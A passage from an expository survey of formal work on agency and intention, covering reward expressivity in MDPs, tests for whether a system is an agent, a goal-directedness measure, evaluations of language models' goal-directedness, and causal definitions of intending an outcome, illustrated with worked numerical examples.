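An MDP is generally more convenient for long series of choices, because the same transition function applies at every step and we can solve the steps one at a time. Benthall and Lujan show how much computation this can save. Suppose a problem has two stages with 100 possible policies each, and only ten situations can arise between them. Checking every combination of policies takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons. Solving the second stage once for each situation and then solving the first stage takes 10 × 100 + 100 = 1,100.

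### Rewards and target states

The reward function in an MDP represents the agent's goal, but the numbers mean little on their own. If the penalties were 2 for braking and 20 for a collision, the car would behave exactly as it does with penalties of 1 and 10. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language and treats the order in which they rank policies as their meaning. Two different reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same order.

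Small additions to a reward can change its meaning. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, adds a reward for running faster than the day before. Unless there is also a penalty for slowing down, the best policy is to alternate between slow and fast days and collect the reward on every fast day.

The other way to state a goal is to name a set of states the agent should reach. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave rewards out of their MDP and ask how likely a policy is to reach a given set of states, such as those in which the car has hit a pedestrian. In the small example, the probability of a collision ranges from 0 to 0.8 depending on the policy, and they measure intention by where the probability under the car's policy falls in this range.

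A reward can express the goal of reaching a set of states. If the agent gets 1 when it first enters the set and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, the value of a policy is its probability of reaching the set. With discounting, the value also depends on how soon the agent arrives. If γ is 0.9, a 0.7 chance of arriving at the first step is worth 0.7, while certain arrival at the fifth step is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

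Target states express compromises less well. If *c* is 3, the car's best plan leads to a collision with probability 0.3, which is neither the highest nor the lowest it could achieve, so the plan isn't the best way to hit the pedestrian or to pass safely. It makes sense only if we also know the penalty for braking.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this for Markov rewards, which may depend on the present state, the action and the next state but not on anything earlier. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A reward expresses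 a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value.

They proved that each of these three types of task includes cases where no Markov reward works. Their main example is an agent that must choose different actions in two states. A van that passes two depots and should load at exactly one of them faces the same problem. The state records which depot the van is at but not whether it has already loaded. Let *x*₁ and *x*₀ be the rewards for loading and not loading at the first depot, and let *y*₁ and *y*₀ be the discounted rewards at the second. The acceptable policies earn *x*₁ + *y*₀ and *x*₀ + *y*₁, and the others earn *x*₁ + *y*₁ and *x*₀ + *y*₀. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the other two.

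Another example involves a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose two cars both brake from far away, so neither is ever near and fast. In that state, the first car would brake and the second would keep its speed. We want the first car and would not accept the second, but no reward can express this preference because both cars have the same value from the start under any reward. This limitation matters if we care about what an agent is disposed to do as well as what it does.

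Abel and Ho restate the theorem as if every finite environment had a task that no reward can express, which is too strong. With one state and two actions, for example, a reward can express any set of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and nearly always found some that no reward could express. These failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies probably don't resemble the tasks people want done, so we can't infer from these experiments how often designers will run into this problem.

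Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that either find a reward that expresses a given task or determine that none exists. The algorithms require a known environment. This limits their use, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward working in both.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences a Markov reward can express if the discount factor can vary from step to step. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory. They must rank every pair of options and contain no cycles. Mixing two options with the same third option must not change which is better (independence), and for any option ranked between two others, some mixture of those two must be equally good (continuity). Under a fifth, new condition, adding the same experience before two possible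 futures may reduce or remove the difference in value between them but can't reverse which is better. The van's task breaks this condition because loading at the second depot is better if the van is empty and worse if it has already loaded.

Adding the missing history to the state solves the van's problem. If the state records whether the van has loaded, a reward of 1 at the second depot for loading when empty, or for driving on when full, expresses the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which an agent in a simulated office receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for three sub-tasks only if it does them in the right order. This solution does not work for the car that never gets near and fast. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that two policies are equally good if they always produce the same history.

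Adding history doesn't help with every goal. Suppose the car should brake as little as possible while keeping the probability of a collision at or below 0.1. The best solution follows "keep, brake" with probability 1/3 and "brake, brake" otherwise, so the probability of a collision is exactly 0.1 and the car brakes 1⅔ times on average. No reward can make this mixture better than both sequences, because its expected return is an average of theirs. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can violate independence and continuity.

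A single numerical reward also cannot always express an absolute priority. Suppose the car should never accept any extra risk of a collision to avoid braking. In the small example, any *c* above 10/3 is enough. But if braking reduced the probability of a collision by only one in a million, *c* would have to be more than a million, and for any finite *c*, some reductions would be too small to justify braking. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which preferences need a reward with two components in strict order of priority. For the car, the first component would count collisions and the second would count brakings. The second would matter only when the options had the same risk of a collision.

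## Deciding whether, and how far, a system is an agent

A modeller can represent anything as a decision-maker in a causal model or a Markov decision process. For example, a rock falling down a hill could be modelled as an agent whose utility is highest at the bottom, and it would appear to maximise that utility very well. Researchers have proposed two ways to test whether a system is an agent. The first is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its policy changes. The second is to measure how well a supposed goal predicts the system's behaviour.

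### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

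To put this in a causal model, they give every ordinary variable a second variable, called its mechanism. The mechanism's value is the rule by which the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. In Bob's model, the mechanism for the payout is the insurer's rule, "pay if the garage burns", and the mechanism for Bob's decision is his policy. Arrows can also run between mechanisms. An arrow from the insurer's rule to Bob's policy means that he would choose differently under some other rule. Changing a mechanism is therefore an intervention that the agent knows about in advance, as the firm in the job market example knows about the law before it chooses how to hire.

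The procedure for finding agents has three steps:

1. Find the arrows. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them, and draw an arrow to the other if it responds. Do this for every pair, mechanisms included.
2. Mark some of the arrows between mechanisms as "terminal". An arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is terminal if *V*'s mechanism still responds when *W* has no further effects, and stops responding when *V* has no effects.
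3. Label the variables. If the arrow is terminal, *V* is a decision and *W* is a utility. Everything else is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

We can try this on Bob's original equations, *I* = *D*, *C* = *D* and *U* = 10*I* − 2*D*, under which burning the garage is worth 8 and leaving it alone is worth 0:

- If the insurer pays only when the garage is still standing, burning it is worth −2 and leaving it alone is worth 10. Bob leaves it alone, so we draw an arrow from the insurer's rule to his policy.
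- If the garage is worth 12 to him instead of 2, burning it is worth −2 and leaving it alone is worth 0. Bob again leaves it alone, so we draw an arrow from the mechanism of his utility to his policy.
- If Alice's car is fireproof, burning the garage is still worth 8. Bob's policy stays the same, so we draw no arrow.

The arrow from Bob's utility is terminal because his utility has no further effects, and he would have no reason to respond to a change in what he values if his choice affected nothing. The arrow from the insurer's rule is not terminal, because Bob would ignore that rule if his utility did not depend on the payout. The procedure therefore labels *D* as a decision, *U* as a utility, and both the payout and the car as chance variables, as we did by hand.

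Bob has to know about each change, and a person can simply be told. For other systems, Kenton and colleagues suggest repeated trials. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise. A mouse that tries to go right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left in nine trials out of ten, trying to go right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that learns will switch to trying left. Moving the cheese in a single trial would not test whether the mouse adapts, because it could not learn of the change.

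Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule. Every agent must choose an optimal policy after every change and break ties consistently, so that it never switches policy for no reason. The procedure could therefore miss an agent that fails to notice a change. It also merges a human and a robot into one agent if they share a utility, and it misses an agent that can benefit itself only by influencing how another agent chooses.

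Arrows between mechanisms can also expose an error in an ordinary influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* had argued that a recommender system has no incentive to change its users' opinions if its utility is the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. If the developers fit them to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would alter the predictions, and the system's policy would adapt. The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not the predictions are fitted this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are a reliable guide to incentives only if no mechanism except an agent's policy responds to other mechanisms.

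### Thermostats and trained controllers

A thermostat switches on a heater whenever the room is below 20 degrees. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on at 18 degrees, and the room gets colder. The thermostat's policy has not changed, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was too warm, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

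The same distinction applies to a controller that learns to regulate temperature by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the room is to 20 degrees. If its developers trained it with a cooler, it would learn to switch the cooler on in a warm room, so the training process is an agent. After training, its policy is usually frozen. A frozen controller that learned with a heater would make the same mistake as the thermostat, and Kenton and colleagues would not call it an agent on its own. They accept that considering how a system came about may be inconvenient, but argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

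A controller with a memory is an awkward intermediate case. If it was trained with both heaters and coolers, it could detect that the room was getting colder and reverse its behaviour without further training. Its behaviour adapts although its program is fixed, so whether its policy has changed depends on whether "policy" means the whole program or the way the controller currently responds to temperature.

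### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. It measures how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random.

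This requires a prediction for each utility function. A perfect maximiser never makes a mistake, so a single mistake would have probability 0 and would refute the hypothesis completely. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a range of noisy maximisers. For each level of expected utility that some policy can achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, measuring randomness by entropy. This policy assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision, it chooses each action with probability

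P(*a*) = exp(β × EU(*a*)) ÷ Σ exp(β × EU(*a*′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions *a*′. The number β, called the rationality parameter, sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. Below 0 it favours worse actions. The goal-directedness of a system that chooses among *n* actions is then

max over β of E[ln P(*a*)] − ln(1/*n*)

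The expectation is over the system's actual behaviour. The first term is the log probability that the best noisy maximiser assigns to each choice the system makes, and the second is the log probability of that choice under a uniform guess.

Take a car that is near a pedestrian and fast, with a collision costing 10, so that braking is worth −4 and keeping its speed is worth −8. Suppose the car brakes on 90 per cent of such occasions. If a noisy maximiser brakes with probability *m*, its average score is 0.9 ln *m* + 0.1 ln(1 − *m*). The derivative, 0.9/*m* − 0.1/(1 − *m*), is zero when *m* = 0.9, so the best noisy maximiser brakes exactly as often as the car does. This requires exp(4β) = 9, or a β of about 0.55. The calculation is then:

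Noisy maximiser: 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325
Uniform guess: ln 0.5 = −0.693
Goal-directedness: −0.325 − (−0.693) = 0.368

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. We can read the figure as the strength of the evidence from one choice. If the car brakes on 18 of 20 occasions, that record is roughly 1,600 times as probable for the noisy maximiser as for a car that chooses at random, since exp(20 × 0.368) ≈ 1,600.

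| How often the car brakes | Goal-directedness in nats |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.368 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.193 |
| 90% | 0.368 |
| 100% | 0.693 |

In the first row, a car that brakes only 10 per cent of the time scores as high as one that brakes 90 per cent, because doing so badly is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

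When a system makes several decisions, we add their scores. In a Markov decision process, we can find the noisy maximiser by working backwards as before, but we replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), where Q is the value of each action. To find the best β, we raise it if the real system earns more reward than the noisy one and lower it if it earns less. A car that always keeps its speed at first and brakes later scores 2 × ln 2 = 1.386 if the penalty for a collision is 3, because this is the best plan with that penalty. If the penalty is 10, the same driving scores about 0.06.

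### Properties of the measure

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score does not change if we multiply the utility by a non-zero number or add a constant to it. Doubling the car's penalties, for example, does not change its goal, so it should not change the score. Earlier methods for inferring rewards used the same formula without adjusting β, so doubling a utility made the predicted behaviour more deterministic and changed the result.

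The score lies between 0 and the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions. A random policy scores 0, and a policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal one or the only worst one. Because the limit grows with the number of decisions, a score of 5 could mean near-perfect pursuit of a goal in a short task and quite aimless behaviour in a long one. The score is also 0 for any goal the system cannot affect, which agrees with the requirement that a football spectator cannot intend his team's victory.

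A system can behave predictably and still score low. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and each is equally likely. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time. The most random policy that finds the cheese as often is to pick a side with equal probability, so the mouse scores 0 for getting cheese.

Often we suspect that a system is pursuing something without knowing what. For example, a recommender system may be trying to influence its users' preferences, but we may not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose the variables that the goal might concern and take the highest score that any utility function over those variables achieves. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are just three possibilities to compare: the mouse wants the cheese, wants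 to avoid it, or doesn't care. For larger problems, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best function, so in general it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If we let the utility depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always suppose that the system wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues note that it would therefore be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. If the system is pursuing something we forgot to include, however, the score may be misleadingly low.

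They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect a goal only through certain intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the goal. If Bob can get the insurance money only by burning the garage, he must score at least as high for the burning as for the money. An analyst can therefore look for evidence in a system's more immediate effects, without waiting to see what it is ultimately after.

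### Experiments on a grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, and most of the row between them is a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than its action would take it. The agent gets a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

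They first took an optimal policy and replaced a fraction of its moves with random ones:

| Share of random moves | Score for the true reward | Score with the reward unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. But the score for the true reward is surprisingly low even when only a tenth of the moves are random. This is probably because the noisy maximiser makes fewer mistakes where they lose more reward, while these policies move randomly equally often everywhere, including beside the cliff. A high β would give their moves towards the cliff almost zero probability, so β has to stay low, and the model then predicts the other moves badly. A system can therefore score poorly because its errors follow a different pattern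 from the one the measure assumes.

In the other experiment, every policy was optimal, and the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. A larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. With the reward unknown, the score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one. With a single goal square, the score was 34.3 for the unknown reward and 37.8 for the true reward. The search for the unknown reward covered a class of functions that includes the true one, so it should have scored at least 37.8, and it probably missed the best function.

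### Where the tests disagree

Suppose the rock in the pipe could have come in eight sizes, only one of which blocks the water. If we treat its size as a decision and blocking the pipe as its utility, its actual size is the only optimal choice and gets the maximum score of ln 8, or 2.08. Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives the better answer, that the rock is not an agent, because the rock would not change size for a different pipe. They make the same objection to an earlier definition of agency that, like this score, considers only what a system actually does.

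The thermostat shows the same difference. If the room is too cold or too warm equally often, a thermostat with a heater always makes the better choice and scores 0.693 per decision for keeping the room comfortable. If the heater is replaced with a cooler, the thermostat always makes the worse choice. Its unsigned score stays at 0.693 while its signed score drops to −0.693, but we would see the drop only by measuring again after the swap. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the circumstances in which we observe the system, and suggest that applying it under interventions may help.

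The measure cannot separate what Bob intends from what he merely causes. Whenever he burns the garage, he gets the payout and Alice loses her car, so wanting either outcome predicts the fire perfectly, and he scores 0.693 for both. Kenton and colleagues' procedure distinguishes the two because Bob's policy changes with the insurer's rule but not with whether the car is fireproof.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure leaves open what makes a variable a mechanism. A model of the mouse can treat the cheese's location as an ordinary variable or as part of a mechanism. The procedure finds an agent only in the second model, although both describe the same mouse. Their measure gives both models the same score. It also allows degrees of agency, and researchers can use it without being able to change every rule in the environment, although they still need to be able to run different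 policies there.

### Does agency depend on the frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can settle whether a system is an agent without some prior choices by the person applying it. They take four conditions of agency from earlier philosophical work and argue that each one depends on such a choice:

- An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it.
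- An agent must be the source of its own actions. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues, who state that their verdict is relative to the variables in the model.
- An agent must have a goal. We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees as wanting exactly that, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour at all. We therefore need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
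- An agent must adapt. A policy that responds differently to different inputs looks adaptive, but it is also a fixed function that always gives the same response to the same input.

They call the full set of choices a reference frame and conclude that agency is relative to it. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to future work.

An example from Kenton and colleagues shows that the labels "decision" and "utility" depend on the frame. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, and the utility if we leave out the readings instead. But all three models contain an agent, and in each of them someone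 is trying to produce a good thermometer. The mouse is better evidence for the stronger claim that a change of frame can make an agent disappear.

MacDermott and colleagues' score also depends on the frame, since it varies with the target variables and the list of available actions. But it supplies part of the principle Abel and colleagues ask for. Every system scores 0 for a reward that is zero everywhere, because such a reward predicts nothing better than a random guess. The broken thermostat still gets the maximum score for keeping its setting at 20 degrees, so we need a test like Kenton and colleagues' to rule it out.

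The question we want to answer often determines much of the choice of frame, so Abel and colleagues go too far when they call that choice arbitrary. If we want to know whether a thermostat will cope with a new cooler, we should leave its designers out of the model, and if we want to know why it switches on at 20 degrees, we should include them. Frames can also be related to one another. A passenger may be still relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and a simple rule converts one speed into the other. There is no general rule of this kind for agency, but MacDermott and colleagues' result about means is a limited rule for how scores for two sets of target variables must compare.

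### Measurements in language models

A low score on a task can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures, including MacDermott and colleagues', for failing to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the capabilities it has:

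(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, and random choices give an average height of 15 cm. A model whose abilities should allow it to reach 17 cm scores 0.5 if it reaches 16 cm. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its poor measurements allow.

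To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues test it on the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model must choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The researchers first have the model only estimate a block's height, and record its errors. They then simulate a model that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. Other tasks involve dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building the towers despite irrelevant text and random changes to the model's actions.

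They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and their results were too uncertain to rule out full goal-directedness in either. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

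The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them. But it covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model that stops taking measurements early may be pursuing that aim quite effectively. The results also provide little evidence about current reasoning models. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but they often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

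*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigating grids with walls. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model was probably not just following habits tied to particular layouts.

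One of their comparisons resembles Kenton and colleagues' test. In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it collected the key every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. An agent that wanted the key only to open the door should have ignored it. The model mostly adapted to the change, but it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

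Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to recover what it represented about the grid. They found a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. The activity held more information about the layout and later steps before the model reasoned about its next move, and more about the immediate move afterwards. Such evidence could help to show whether a model that goes the wrong way has misjudged where the goal is or is not heading for the goal at all.

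## Testing what an action was meant to affect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) formalize the question of whether Bob would still burn his garage if an outcome were guaranteed. They apply the resulting test to the agent's own beliefs and utilities. Halpern and Meir Friedenberg return to the subject in *Intents in Actions* (2025), a paper for a conference on artificial intelligence and law.

### The definitions

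Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give separate definitions of intending an action, intending to affect a variable, and intending to bring about a particular value of that variable.

An agent intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects at least as much utility from it as from any alternative. Comparing utilities rules out accidents, such as Louis running over the pedestrian, and requiring an alternative rules out epileptic seizures. In a harder case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that connects him to his falling companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that he had no alternative at that moment, so he did not intend to let go. This verdict depends on which actions the modeller lists. Likewise, someone who obeys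 a gunman acts intentionally if the model includes the option of refusing and dying, but not otherwise.

To find out which variables an agent intends to affect, we compare its action *a* with a reference set, REF(*a*), which contains one or more of the alternatives. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of outcome variables, **O**.
2. In every setting the agent considers possible, fix the variables in **O** at the values that *a* would give them in that setting.
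3. Work out the expected utility of each action in the reference set with those variables fixed. **O** passes if at least one of these actions is now as good as *a* or better:

   EU(*a*) ≤ max over *a*′ in REF(*a*) of EU(*a*′, with **O** fixed as under *a*)

4. Do the same for other sets, and keep only the minimal ones, which are the passing sets that contain no smaller passing set.

The agent intends to affect any variable that belongs to a minimal set. The smaller sets include the empty set, in which no variable is fixed.

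An agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, considers the value a possible result of its action, and expects no other possible value to be better. When nothing is uncertain, the action has only one possible result, so the last two conditions hold automatically. They matter when the result is uncertain, as when a patient with lung cancer will die without an operation that cures her with probability 0.6 and otherwise kills her. If a cure is worth 100 to the doctor and operating costs 5, operating is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the patient would instead have the same outcome without the operation as with it, doing nothing would be worth 60, more than operating, so the doctor intends to affect whether she lives. Both results are possible, but survival is better, so the doctor intends to cure her even if she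 dies on the operating table.

Requiring an intended value to be the best one is strict. It implies that in a lottery with one prize of £5 million and several of £10,000, a buyer who wants the money intends to win the jackpot but not a smaller prize. Ashton objects that an outcome may be good enough without being the best. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that "intends" sounds strange here. They suggest that "hopes" is a better word when the result is uncertain, and that a person can hope for any reasonably good result. But low odds can't fully explain why "intends" sounds strange, because the long-range assassin still intends to kill.

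### Bob's money and Alice's car

In Bob's simplest model, he can either burn the garage or leave it alone. The money has a utility of 10 for him and the burning itself has a utility of −2, so burning the garage has a total utility of 8.

| Outcomes fixed as if he had burned it | Leaving it alone is worth | Passes? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | – |
| Money | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Car | 0 | No | – |
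| Money and car | 10 | Yes | No |

Bob therefore intends to get the money. The set containing both the money and the car also passes the test, but only because the money passes alone, so the minimality condition excludes the larger set.

The test also identifies the means if the model has a variable for it. If we fix the burning of the garage, Bob loses the garage and the insurer pays even if he does nothing, so doing nothing is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Lighting the fire is also worth 8, and the test only requires doing nothing to be worth at least as much. Fixing the money alone still makes doing nothing worth 10. The burning and the money each form a minimal set, so Bob intends to affect each of them. Oddly, if we take the definition literally, we can't say that he intends to affect them jointly, because no minimal set contains both.

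Ashton restates the minimality condition so that we compare a set only with smaller sets that still contain the variable in question. If we are asking about the car, the set of money and car would then be minimal, because the only smaller set containing the car is the car alone, which fails. It would follow that Bob intends to affect Alice's car. By the same reasoning, the man who bombs his own plane for the insurance would directly intend the passengers' deaths, the opposite of what Ashton concludes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by comparing the set with every smaller one.

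Ashton also questions the utilities that the test requires. To fix the money, we had to assign a utility to a world in which the insurer pays for a garage that is still standing, which Bob's equations rule out. Ashton asks whether a utility function that covers such worlds implicitly contains causal information. This seems harmless for Bob, who would obviously be glad of the money even with his garage intact. It is less clear for a chess player who wants a trophy only if she has won it. Suppose that playing has a utility of -2 for her and winning the trophy has a utility of 10, but a trophy that arrives in the post is worth nothing. Playing is then worth 8 if she is sure to win, and staying at home is worth 0 even with the trophy fixed. No set passes, so under this test she does not intend to get the trophy. To get a sensible answer, we would need a variable for winning the match, but it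 is hard to imagine fixing that variable if she stays at home.

### Louis and his two victims

In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and going to jail is worth −200. Suppose he thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of going to jail if he plants the bomb and none if he doesn't. Planting it is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, so Louis wouldn't plant the bomb. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0, so he would still plant it. Louis therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

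Now suppose each death is worth 50 to Louis, and planting the bomb is still worth 80. If Rufus's death were certain anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. Likewise, if Sibella's death were certain, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Testing one outcome at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither death. But if both deaths were certain, doing nothing would be worth 100, and he would not plant the bomb. Since fixing any smaller set of outcomes would not change his choice, he intends to affect both.

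The result is less obvious when one death matters much more to him than the other. Let Rufus's death be worth 90 and Sibella's 10, and vary the risk of jail:

| Chance of jail | Planting the bomb | Nothing, Rufus's death fixed | Nothing, Sibella's death fixed | Nothing, both fixed | Deaths Louis intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 95 | 90 | 10 | 100 | Both |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 10 | 100 | Rufus's |
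| 47.5% | 5 | 90 | 10 | 100 | Both |

Louis wants Sibella dead equally in every row. When the risk is small, her death alone would be enough to make him plant the bomb. When it is large, he wouldn't plant the bomb for Rufus's death alone. He intends her death in both cases. In between, her death is neither enough by itself nor needed, and he doesn't intend it. This seems a reasonable account of what it means to act for a reason, although it implies that a prosecutor might have to know how likely Louis thought the police were to catch him before deciding whether he meant to kill Sibella.

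### Choosing the alternatives

Bob and Louis each have one alternative, so only one reference set is possible for each of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that when there are more alternatives, comparing an action with all of them can give the wrong answer. For example, Daniel is a philanthropist who cares equally about schools and clinics, each of which is worth 1 to him. Programme 1 supports five schools and four clinics, and programme 2 supports two schools and five clinics. Either costs him 1 in overheads. Programme 1 is therefore worth 8, programme 2 is worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0, so he chooses programme 1.

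| Outcomes fixed as under programme 1 | Programme 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Five schools | 9 | 5 |
| Four clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, holding support for the schools fixed is enough, because Daniel could then switch to programme 2 and get 9. Holding support for the clinics fixed is never enough by itself. The definition therefore implies that he intends to support schools but not clinics, although he cares about them equally. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, both must be held fixed, so the definition implies that he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer this answer.

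What an agent intends can depend on the reference set, even when each set contains only one alternative. In one example, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, or one that pays $1,000 and pleases his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and working costs 1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 7. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because not working would be worth at least 7 only if both outcomes were fixed, so that he got them anyway (5 + 3 = 8). If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her. That job is worth 6 and already pays the same money, so fixing the money makes no difference, but fixing the outcome that she is impressed raises the job's value to 9.

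Neither answer seems wrong. One explains why he works, and the other why he took this job instead of that one. Daniel's case looks less paradoxical when we read it the same way. Programme 1 supports three more schools than programme 2 and one fewer clinic, so the clinics can hardly be why he preferred it. But his reason for choosing one programme over the other need not cover everything he intends.

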